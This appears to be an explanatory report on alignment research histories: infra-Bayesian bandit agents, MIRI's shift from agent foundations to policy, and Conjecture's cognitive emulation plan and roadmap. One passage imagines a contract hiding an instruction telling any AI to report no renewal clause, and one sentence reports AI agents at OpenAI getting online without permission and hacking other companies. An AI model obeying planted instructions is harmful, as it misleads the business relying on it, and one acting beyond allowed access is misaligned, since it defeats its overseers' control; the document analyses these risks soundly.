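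Infra-Bayesianism has moved closer to working software. Brittany Gelb wrote a newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own. Aryal and colleagues observed that few people had turned the theory into learning agents, and they built what they describe as the first one. In their main test, the agent chooses between two arms, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with an estimate. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with someone who knows the true situation.

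| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong estimate, and no better than one with a correct estimate. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret. The experiment shows that the mathematics can be implemented as a program that behaves as the theory predicts. It is much weaker evidence that developers should prefer such agents, since that depends on how often their estimates are badly wrong and how serious the errors are. The software also handles only small problems with a short list of hypotheses and no planning over several steps.

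Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) dealt with a learner that repeatedly chooses among options while an adversary picks the outcomes, within limits the learner doesn't know. The learner's regret is how far its reward falls short of the most that a player who knew the limits could guarantee against any adversary. Kosoy showed that for a large class of these problems, total regret need grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If it equals the square root, the learner falls short by 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The result did not show that a computer could find the right choices in a reasonable time, which becomes a concern with larger problems.

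Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards and limits follow linear equations and the options and outcomes form simple round shapes. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and its regret still grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist for them. An AI system in the real world would face problems far messier than linear equations, so a practical version of the theory would have to rely on approximations or other special cases. Kosoy is continuing the research at the Technion in Haifa and at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

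## Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team and turned to policy

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024 because its leaders no longer expected the team's mathematics to produce useful results before companies built smarter-than-human AI. They had also come to think they had a small chance of persuading governments to stop those companies. They made this decision three and a half years after the 2017 program failed.

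### Two years without a plan

When MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 program, they had nothing to replace it with. They spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, according to Malo Bourgon's January 2024 strategy update. MIRI also held long discussions with other people working on the dangers of AI and helped set up a co-working space for groups such as Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

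MIRI's leaders did not find a technical plan they believed in. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI judged that most researchers in the field were either working on problems unrelated to the main difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

In February 2023 Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, began a trial as CEO, and MIRI made the appointment official in June. He had handled much of the day-to-day running for years while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Gretta Duleba (2023), the new communications manager, made the changes public in October in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. Soares explained that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that growing awareness of AI had opened political possibilities that Bourgon was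 better placed to use.

The announcement also said that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which technical work was promising, so the board now gave each of them a budget to spend as he saw fit, in addition to the research MIRI funded as an organization. A team's future could therefore depend on the confidence of one or two people. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team, and both were losing hope in that kind of work.

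### The argument for buying time

Bourgon's update explained why policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At its present pace, alignment research will not succeed before someone builds smarter-than-human AI, and the likely result is human extinction.
2. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the public and politicians have taken this danger more seriously, so an international agreement to halt development has become conceivable.
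3. A halt would give humanity time to find a way forward.
4. MIRI can therefore do more good by working for a halt than by doing research.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. The case for policy therefore rested on comparing small probabilities that MIRI had no good way to measure.

The first step combines a forecast about AI with a judgment about alignment research. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the fall of 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. This was sooner than MIRI's researchers had expected in 2017. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long public statement of its case, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but treats a wait of two decades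 as only moderately surprising. Slow research could still matter if the wait were that long.

MIRI's judgment about the pace of research drew on its own disappointments and its low opinion of most other approaches. Researchers who think prosaic alignment is making real progress would reject that judgment. In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one reader argued that humanity's best hope was that MIRI's case had a flaw, so MIRI should spend more time on informed sceptics. Another replied that policymakers new to the subject mattered more, and that MIRI had already published more exchanges with its critics than almost any other organization in the field.

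Clara Collier later made a more specific objection in a review for *Asterisk Magazine*. She wrote that MIRI's case had hardly changed since it imagined hand-coded systems, even though today's AI systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Duncan Sabien answered that the case had never depended on how engineers build AI. In his view, a powerful system that doesn't care about people is far easier to make than one that does, and deep learning makes matters worse because developers understand the resulting systems less well. This explains how MIRI could keep its conclusion when the technology changed. But a general argument can't settle how often training on human writing produces dangerous aims, which is partly a question for experiments.

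The evidence for the second step was mostly that AI risk was getting attention from the public and the government. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Harlan Stewart reported in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on AI risk, where Senator Chuck Schumer began by asking each of them how likely a doomsday scenario was.

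MIRI was surprised to find the public receptive to its arguments. In the comments on her announcement, Duleba wrote that the prevailing view at MIRI had long been that it should avoid saying too much about how powerful AI could become, in case this encouraged developers to hurry. Staff were also used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments, and had assumed the public would too.

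Winning attention is still far from securing an enforceable treaty. One critic in the newsletter discussion thought a halt would require a frightening incident, which might create the necessary consensus whether or not MIRI had campaigned for a halt. Bourgon's update contained a partial answer. It said early groundwork could be useful after a serious but survivable disaster, and that governments unwilling to halt AI could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later. This seems right, because officials who want to act quickly after an incident will need workable plans, which take time to write.

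### A research institute in politics

In a note in the strategy update, a dissenter within MIRI argued that even if a halt is the best goal, MIRI is not necessarily the right organization to pursue it. The dissenter accepted a short-term push on policy but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. They recommended technical work that would support regulators, such as research on safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years.

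A member of MIRI's staff had already written in a comment on the October announcement that direct talks with policymakers were "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". MIRI's status as a charity also limits how much of its budget, including paid staff time, it can spend on influencing legislation. Duleba thought at the time that MIRI was unlikely to set up a full policy division and would advise other groups instead. She also conceded that MIRI had made a mistake by not foreseeing how readers would take the *TIME* article's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

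Some reactions to the update were harsher. One commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Others wondered whether staff MIRI had recruited for their mathematical ability and optimism about alignment could do such different work.

MIRI responded mostly by hiring new people. By April 2024 it was starting a Technical Governance Team with two members, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart reported that it hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. The team was to study the technical side of regulation, respond to government consultations and advise policymakers. This was close to the request in the dissenting note, and it used skills that a research institute could plausibly claim to have.

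### The team leaves

The agent foundations researchers had no comparable place in the new plan. MIRI announced in June 2024 that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and manages another project's donations. They decided against both and gave no reason in the announcement.

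MIRI described this as "parting ways". Abram Demski wrote that August that the institute had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for jobs and grants then took more. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. One reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at what was then his highest tier to earn a normal salary, and several readers urged him to add more expensive tiers.

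Demski planned to keep working on the tiling agents problem and hoped to work more openly. MIRI's secrecy had left him "somewhat burned-out", and he thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research down, though some of his colleagues disagreed. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he had never been clear what. This is a weakness in the plan behind the research that faster progress on the mathematics would not have fixed.

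The other members also left to become independent researchers. A supporter trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for them wrote that it would probably work for most, but that they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. The likely short-term solution was an umbrella organization for separate projects. The supporter had first drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the team that they would be better off outside an institute that had lost hope in their work. Another reader added that the researchers might now get money more easily from funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

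### Too slow, or not good enough

An organization may close a research team because it thinks the research is bad, the research is too slow, or other work has become more valuable. The reason matters to funders and researchers considering the same field. Bad research is not worth continuing, but slow research may be worth continuing for a funder who expects AGI later than MIRI does. If MIRI found a better use for its own staff and money, a mathematician with no talent for politics has little reason to make the same change.

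MIRI's stated reason for closing the team was that the research was too slow. In its June newsletter, MIRI wrote that AI had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had less and less hope that such work would produce important results in time. It had already said in its January strategy update that policy and communications were now more promising. MIRI praised some of the team's work as "stellar" and never said that the research was bad.

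Other evidence suggests that MIRI's praise for the departing researchers was sincere. Several people at MIRI told Demski that he should carry on with roughly the same research. Sabien, who still worked there in late 2025, called the team "a slam dunk at the time", though he was speaking for himself. Lack of money does not explain the closure either. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held when it ran fundraisers.

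Slow research is harder to tell apart from bad research than MIRI's wording suggests, because research may be slow when it asks the wrong questions. A reader of the newsletter asked for a review of what the agent foundations work had achieved and where it had gone wrong, but MIRI does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the leaders' pessimism came from faster progress in AI and how much from disappointment with the results.

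### Theory as a hedge

Several readers thought MIRI should have kept some theoretical research in case the new strategy worked. The point of a halt, one of them argued, is to use the extra time for something, so why stop supporting research on problems that somebody will have to solve? Another argued that a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful alignment research during it. What matters on this view is the amount of time multiplied by the rate of progress:

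$$\text{progress before AGI} = (T + D) \times r$$

Here $T$ is the number of years left without a halt, $D$ is the number of years a halt would add, and $r$ is the rate of useful research. If $T$ is 10, a ten-year halt doubles the total useful research, and so does doubling the rate. Doing both quadruples it. An extra researcher also becomes more valuable as the expected halt gets longer, so if MIRI's policy work succeeded, it would strengthen the case for the research MIRI had dropped.

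Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the discussion that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep funding it, although Bensinger thought it good on balance that the research existed. MIRI was open to both technical and other projects, whether or not they depended on a halt to be useful. But his reply did not help the researchers find another home after their best-known supporter had just withdrawn.

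Soares and Yudkowsky also held the unusual view that researchers should use a halt to find ways to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and then leave technical alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They thought people should not attempt it at their present level of intelligence. This view gives less reason to fund theory now, though one commenter pointed out that those smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

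The supporter who had drafted the open letter gave a different reason to continue theoretical work: AI systems might soon speed up research, and the field should have its questions ready. That argument has become more persuasive. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), highlighted a memo on the implications of an OpenAI model solving a very well-known open problem in mathematics. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics, but much of its difficulty has been in deciding what to prove, and a system that excels at finding proofs may help less with that.

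### What the new strategy has produced

The Technical Governance Team has mainly studied how a halt could work. Countries would agree to stop only if they could check that others had stopped too, so the team examines how inspectors could locate advanced AI chips and determine what they are used for. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement. In another paper, the team compared four ways the world might govern AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That conclusion depends heavily on MIRI's view of how dangerous the technology is, but the verification work could help governments that want a much weaker agreement. The team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2026, and it was still publishing guides to chip verification on its *MIRI TGT Blog* that September.

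The communications team had about seven full-time staff by the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Its largest project was their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on September 16, 2025, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and by June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that it was not yet clear whether they would act on it.

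To fund the new work, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025. MIRI (2025) aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million coming from donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching the first $1.6 million. MIRI later reported that it had raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching funds, for a total of about $3.4 million. Donors gave roughly three times as much as in 2019, but less than half of the $4.4 million sought from them. MIRI had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve even without new donations, and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so the shortfall was not an emergency. By June 2026 it had received further donations that it called generous.

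### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI now regularly takes part in public debate about AI. In the second quarter of 2026, it published an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and Soares appeared on a panel hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the event by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence. In October, *Fortune* published *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), a profile of Soares, who had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

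Politicians and people in the industry have moved somewhat closer to MIRI's position. Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the existential threat of AI in April 2026, and in June the AI company Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. By the autumn, MIRI was citing calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this MIRI caused, because AI also became much more capable over the same period. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies, which would have alarmed people who had never heard of the book. No government has agreed to the international halt that MIRI wants.

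MIRI has also widened its audience. Its daily news service, AI StopWatch, covers jobs, privacy and robots as well, hoping that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the argument about extinction. In November 2026, MIRI and the agency Don't Panic started an advertising campaign that included a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the investment but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it did not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill people. Another reader thought this mattered less, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone.

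## How Conjecture's cognitive emulation was meant to work

MIRI turned to politics because its leaders knew of no technical plan they believed in, but Conjecture thought it had found one. In February 2023 it published a plan, called cognitive emulation (CoEm), to build AI systems from human-like reasoning steps. These systems would not share human values, but Conjecture expected that people could use them safely for difficult work, including alignment research.

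### Bounded instead of aligned

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set a more modest goal than full alignment. People could leave a fully aligned AI to pursue humanity's interests without supervision, but a cognitive emulation system (CoEm) would need a careful user, and a malicious or negligent one could still do great harm with it. Conjecture wanted boundedness, meaning that people could say in advance what a system cannot do.

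Testing alone can't establish this, because tests find only some of a system's abilities. To rule out dangerous abilities, a developer needs a limit from the other direction:

$$\text{abilities found in tests} \subseteq \text{all abilities} \subseteq \text{abilities the design allows}$$

Conjecture gave the example of GPT-3, whose users discovered many of its abilities long after OpenAI released it and were still finding new uses and unexplained failures in 2023. Developers can predict how much a model's average error will fall as they make it larger, but Conjecture pointed out that they cannot use this to predict which abilities will appear. They might not notice when a harmless system becomes dangerous.

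Conjecture thought the problem was "Magic", its word for computation that works although nobody understands how. Most of machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. AI companies usually give their systems new abilities by adding more Magic, for example by training larger networks. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was and why it was there. It compared this to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers can turn the protection off, but only in sections they mark "unsafe", so anyone reading the code knows where to look for those errors.

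### Emulating reasoning, not brains

Conjecture planned to build a cognitive emulation, or CoEm, by reproducing the steps in a person's thinking, not the neurons in their brain. Each step could run on a neural network or ordinary code. Conjecture wanted people to trust a CoEm because they could understand the system itself. By contrast, people might trust an accurate computer simulation of a person's brain, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", because they trusted the original person, but the simulation would be a huge computation that nobody understood.

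Each component had to produce the outputs and effects of the human step it replaced. It also was not allowed to "leak", meaning that nothing strange should happen in the background unless the design made it explicit. Conjecture's proposed test for the complete system was whether CoEms could replace the people in a procedure without drastically changing how the procedure worked.

Conjecture thought that people are not reliably good, but that societies have long experience of how they go wrong. Laws and institutions rely on nobody having abilities far beyond the human range. For instance, a rule that two managers must approve every payment works because a dishonest clerk will usually struggle to fool both. A far more capable system might fool them easily. Conjecture also expected CoEms to be about as easy to redirect as people, who will work hard at arbitrary goals, such as finishing a video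 game a few seconds faster. It thought developers could mostly leave human emotions, values and desires out of CoEms.

### Building a system from steps

The February 2023 post gave few technical details. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) filled in some of the design. It describes libraries of "AI macros", reusable procedures for tasks a person could do. Developers would train language models for specific, predictable jobs and use them sparingly. When a new kind of task came up, the system would build a module for it with a person involved. Conjecture ruled out unlimited scaling of models, autonomous agents, large black boxes, and using gradient descent to shape a system's behaviour from start to finish.

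In February 2024, Leahy named fine-tuning, synthetic data and scaffolding as the methods for making each step reliable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on examples of a particular task. Synthetic data is computer-generated examples, often with the right answers attached. Scaffolding is ordinary software that calls a model, checks its output and passes it on. Leahy wrote that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but that if given ten simple tasks, it would do all ten in order, every time.

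Conjecture did not publish a complete system of this kind, but an invented example shows how one might work. A business has 300 supplier contracts and wants to find those that renew automatically unless it gives more than 60 days' notice. The system takes each contract through the following steps:

| Step | Who or what does it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the contract into clauses | Code | The numbered clauses |
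| 2. Decide whether each clause concerns automatic renewal | Language model | Yes or no for each clause |
| 3. Copy the words that give the notice period | Language model | "three months" |
| 4. Check that these words appear in the clause | Code | Pass or fail |
| 5. Turn the words into a number and a unit | Language model | 3, months |
| 6. Convert to days and compare with 60 | Code | About 90 days, over the limit |
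| 7. Refer failed checks and conflicting clauses to a person | Code | The reason for the referral |
| 8. Decide what to do about the contract | Person | The decision and who made it |

To improve step 5, developers could write a program that generates thousands of clauses with known notice periods, fine-tune the model on most of them and test it on the rest. If the system misses a contract, a reviewer can use the record to find the step that failed, and developers can fix that step without retraining the others. Like Ought's process-based supervision, this lets people check the steps as well as the result.

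But as with Elicit, the record does not show what happened inside the model. If the model classifies a clause that extends a contract "for successive periods of one year" as unrelated to renewal, a reviewer can see the mistake, but not why the model made it or which other clauses would cause the same one. A contract might also contain a hidden instruction for any AI system to report that the contract has no renewal clause. A human clerk would probably find this suspicious, but a language model might follow it. That would be a leak in Conjecture's sense, and step 4 would not catch it, because it checks only the clauses the model has already selected.

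### Where the limits come from

The contract system's clearest limits come from ordinary code, and they hold even though the language model is a black box. No step sends emails or spends money, so if the surrounding software is secure, the system can't do either, whatever the model writes. In step 2, the code can reject any answer except "yes" or "no".

Developers would find it harder to limit the model itself. A model trained on much of the internet may be able to write a computer virus even if its only job is to read contracts. Conjecture's plan to train models for narrow purposes might reduce such hidden abilities, but the company did not publish a way to show that a model lacks them.

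Even if developers know the limits of every part, the whole system may be able to do much more, so how the parts fit together matters as much as the parts themselves. For example, a NAND gate is a tiny circuit that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It can do almost nothing alone, but engineers can build any digital circuit from enough of them.

The contract system follows the same eight steps every time, which makes it fairly easy to analyse. A system that chose its own steps would be much harder to check. If it has $k$ kinds of step and can arrange them in sequences of length $n$, the number of possible sequences is $k^n$. With 50 kinds of step and ten places to fill, that comes to

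$$50^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{16}$$

Nobody could test every sequence, so developers would need a general rule, such as a ban on any sequence that changes the system's own code, and software to enforce it.

*Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, which three readers wrote in March 2023, raised a related problem about learning. A neuroscientist who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the child will be able to do at 30. A CoEm that learned from experience might be just as hard to predict. One of the three, Charlotte, argued that humans and advanced AI systems can in principle compute anything that is computable. On this view, their limits come from how long a task takes and how many errors they make, so faster hardware or more practice could raise those limits.

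"Human-level" isn't a fixed limit either. A commenter on the original post pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented a better way to write numbers. A system that found similarly useful tricks could become much more capable than its developers expected while still reasoning in a human-like way.

Leahy accepted that a user could remove the limits. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (April 2023) quotes his remarks from a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, and that the result would be deadly. He wanted a system that a responsible user could put to extreme uses without dying, by following an exact protocol.

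Boundedness therefore depends partly on the people who control the settings. Conjecture acknowledged this when it wrote that a successful CoEm would replace the danger of misalignment with the danger of misuse. This would still be an improvement if, as Conjecture believed, even a careful developer cannot yet build very powerful AI safely. But the system's security would then matter as much as its design. Leahy wanted to work closely with governments to protect it, and to offer other developers whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* objected that from outside, a secret CoEm would look much like any other company's secret AI, so the public would have to take its safety on trust. Competitors might also copy the design without the safeguards.

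### Objections and Conjecture's replies

Many commenters on Conjecture's original post thought it was too vague to assess. One described it as a list of desirable properties, not a research agenda, because it did not explain how to achieve them. Others asked for an example of an experiment. One guessed that Conjecture would study the internal parts of language models until it could explain them, and added that the one result of this type the commenter had examined closely applied only to very simple models.

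Conjecture had said in the post that it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. When the three readers published their questions, Conjecture thanked them and promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether it was still coming, but Conjecture does not appear to have published it. Conjecture did answer some of the questions in the later documents, for example by naming fine-tuned models and ordinary software as the building blocks. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for leaving out a training method that competitors could use, but a weaker one for publishing no test scores, since a score usually reveals little about how a system works.

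Commenters also doubted that a CoEm could compete with systems that companies train end to end. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI would be slower, and gave chess as an example. IBM's Deep Blue needed a lot of specialized human work, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger. One commenter thought it was too late to start such a project, and would have liked it more seven years earlier. Another pointed to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival started about seven years late with different technology and finished at about the same time.

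Conjecture argued that customers would prefer a system they could control. *Our Story*, a web page about the company's history, compared language models to aircraft engines and CoEm to the aeroplane. It said the Wright brothers beat their rivals because they worked out how to control a glider before they worried about the engine. Leahy wrote in 2024 that businesses want AI that follows instructions exactly, and that Conjecture was already working with its first enterprise customers. The argument is good for jobs like reviewing contracts, where mistakes are costly and the steps are familiar. It is less convincing for research or complex programming, where customers may accept some unreliability in exchange for greater ability. Unlike an aeroplane its pilot can't control, a language model can be very useful before its developers know its limits.

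It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that a language model performs a step the way a person would. Conjecture wanted systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. An amateur player replied that they found good moves mostly through an intuition they could not explain, and that AlphaZero seemed to work the same way. If so, a chess program that faithfully imitated human thinking would contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture could answer that it had already counted intuition as Magic and had promised only to reduce it. But intuition may be the hardest part of expert work to break into explicit steps, so much of what makes an expert valuable might stay inside the black box.

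The problem is worse if, as Conjecture itself wrote in July 2023, large language models use logic entirely different from human thinking. Even if a model's answers closely matched a person's on thousands of test cases, the model might still reach them in some other way and fail on an unusual case. Another commenter pointed out that splitting a system into components does not automatically make it easier to understand, so Conjecture would have to show that a particular design did.

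Wei Dai, who also took part in the debate about Ought, challenged the idea that the human range is safe. Conjecture had written that people have a lot of experience building safe and beneficial systems in that range. Dai answered that people do not even know how to build a company whose leaders reliably behave well. Another reader replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than in Victorian times.

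Running many CoEms at high speed would also make their work hard to check. Conjecture wanted CoEms to accelerate alignment research vastly. A commenter noted that a single human-level system running at human speed would achieve no more than hiring someone, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system. Together they would do a million person-years of work in a year. Each step might be easy to read, but people could read only a tiny fraction of the record. They would have to rely on samples or other AI systems to check the rest, and Conjecture did not explain how those checks would stay trustworthy.

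### The cognitive software roadmap

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) made cognitive emulation the last of its five phases. Leahy and Alfour argued that developers should treat AI as software and build it to the standards of good engineering. By "cognitive software" they meant programs for work that someone could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but could not yet write as ordinary code. Engineers can test the parts of an ordinary program separately, but not those of a neural network, where fixing one problem often creates another.

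| Phase | Plan | Progress by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Tactics, a platform for building and running programs that call language models | Open to users |
| 2. Programming language | CTAC, a language with model calls built in | Early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Add more tasks of similar difficulty while keeping the system manageable | Some debugging tools in use inside the company |
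| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach models to do harder tasks while checking what they learn | "Highly speculative" research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that emulate human reasoning | Some work done, details held back |

Leahy and Alfour started with infrastructure because poor software tools had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had. They modelled CTAC partly on Ltac, a language that mathematicians use with the proof checker Coq. In Ltac, a programmer can have the proof return automatically to its earlier state if a step fails. A similar command in CTAC could undo the changes made by a failed model call. They also considered commands that would have a model review the program's recent actions, or turn a successful series of actions into a reusable procedure.

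Leahy and Alfour's example for the third phase was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, or "skills". GPT-4 never controls the game directly, and it can build new skills out of old ones. People can therefore read what the system has learned, and it can improve without a more powerful model. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that a similar system with control of an ordinary computer would be unsafe by default. They wanted people to review each program before it ran, monitor it while it ran and study the record afterwards.

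Voyager also shows that a collection of readable programs can still be confusing. It began with sensible skills such as making a chest, but later produced overlapping ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Anyone checking a large library would have to work out how hundreds of similar programs interact. Leahy and Alfour called this the main problem for the third phase and suggested better debuggers and measures of complexity, but did not claim to have solved it.

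The fourth phase dealt with the knowledge already in a model. Leahy and Alfour wrote that developers who start from an existing language model can't know everything in it, and that reverse engineering seemed hopeless. They imagined an "empty language model" that would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had inferred from each one and reverse any change they did not want. Conjecture could not afford to build one, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. This left a gap in the safety case, because fine-tuning does not reveal the limits of what a model already contains.

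The essay also appeared on LessWrong as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. One reader there, who had liked Conjecture's earlier focus on AI that could kill or disempower everyone, thought the company had "lost the plot" by attacking AI art and coding assistants. The essay's engineering proposals address the same lack of understanding that worried Conjecture in 2023, though much of the essay is about low-quality AI content. The proposals also depend on politics, because Leahy and Alfour assumed the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence.

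### What Conjecture tested and published

No public result tested the central claim that a system built from human-like steps can do difficult work while staying within limits its developers know in advance. Conjecture published essays, the Tactics platform and an early version of CTAC. The posts that followed the roadmap on Conjecture's website that December were tutorials for building a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. The tutorials showed that people could write small programs with the tools, but not that those programs were unusually safe or reliable.

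Leahy's most specific claim was that a CoEm that can do a task once can do it "arbitrarily many times without fault". He did not give an error rate or describe the tasks. Developers can usually set a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so repeating an identical task would prove little. The harder question is whether it succeeds on new inputs of the same kind. If a system completes $n$ varied trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that

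$$\text{error rate} \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 trials without an error would support an error rate below about 0.1%. As with Ought's trees, small errors add up. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a program with 1,000 independent steps would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

To test boundedness, Conjecture could have listed things that a CoEm could not do and invited outsiders to make it do them. A single success would have disproved the list, though it might still have been wrong if everyone failed. The company could also have given a CoEm and an ordinary language model the same tasks to measure how much the limits reduced the CoEm's abilities.

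The closest evidence from outside Conjecture is the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. It suggests that breaking a task into small steps and using ordinary software alongside language models can make the models very reliable when the strategy is already known. Meyerson and colleagues did not test what else the models could do.

### Comparison with the agents of 2026

In July 2023 Conjecture contrasted its plan with what it considered the risky default, in which companies would train an extremely capable model, make it as general as possible, build agents on top of it and give them open access to tools. This fairly describes the agents that AI companies sell in 2026. Like a CoEm, they combine language models with ordinary software, and developers can log the commands the agents run. But an agent's model usually decides what to do next, whereas the developers of the contract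 system fixed the order of its steps.

An agent with the same job might receive all 300 contracts and a one-sentence instruction. It could write its own search program, find that some contracts put the notice period in an appendix, and change its method. The fixed system would miss those contracts unless someone had planned for them. But the business would know much less in advance about what the agent might do, particularly if the agent also had access to email and the internet.

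Recent progress has come largely from having models do more of the reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, attributes a likely speed-up in AI progress to models using more computation when they answer questions. They do this mainly by writing long chains of thought, which developers train with reinforcement learning. Conjecture had hoped instead to make its systems more capable by adding parts that people understood. A long chain of thought is also readable, but it is not a series of separate steps that developers have tested.

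Developers can still put a modern model inside a fixed program like the contract system. Strict code would limit what the model could do to the outside world, however capable it was. But developers would give up the model's freedom to choose its own method, which is much of the reason people use agents.

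## Conjecture from founding to closure

Conjecture existed for four years. Its founders spent most of the first year trying several ways of understanding language models. They decided that most of this work had brought them no closer to solving alignment, and then committed the company to a single plan, cognitive emulation. They hoped to pay for the research by selling products, which worried some other people in the field from the beginning.

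### Out of EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online collective of volunteers who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, partly so that safety researchers outside the big companies could study such models. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A month later Leahy and Black started Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company of more than 30 people that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. They began with five employees. According to the EA Forum, most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI.

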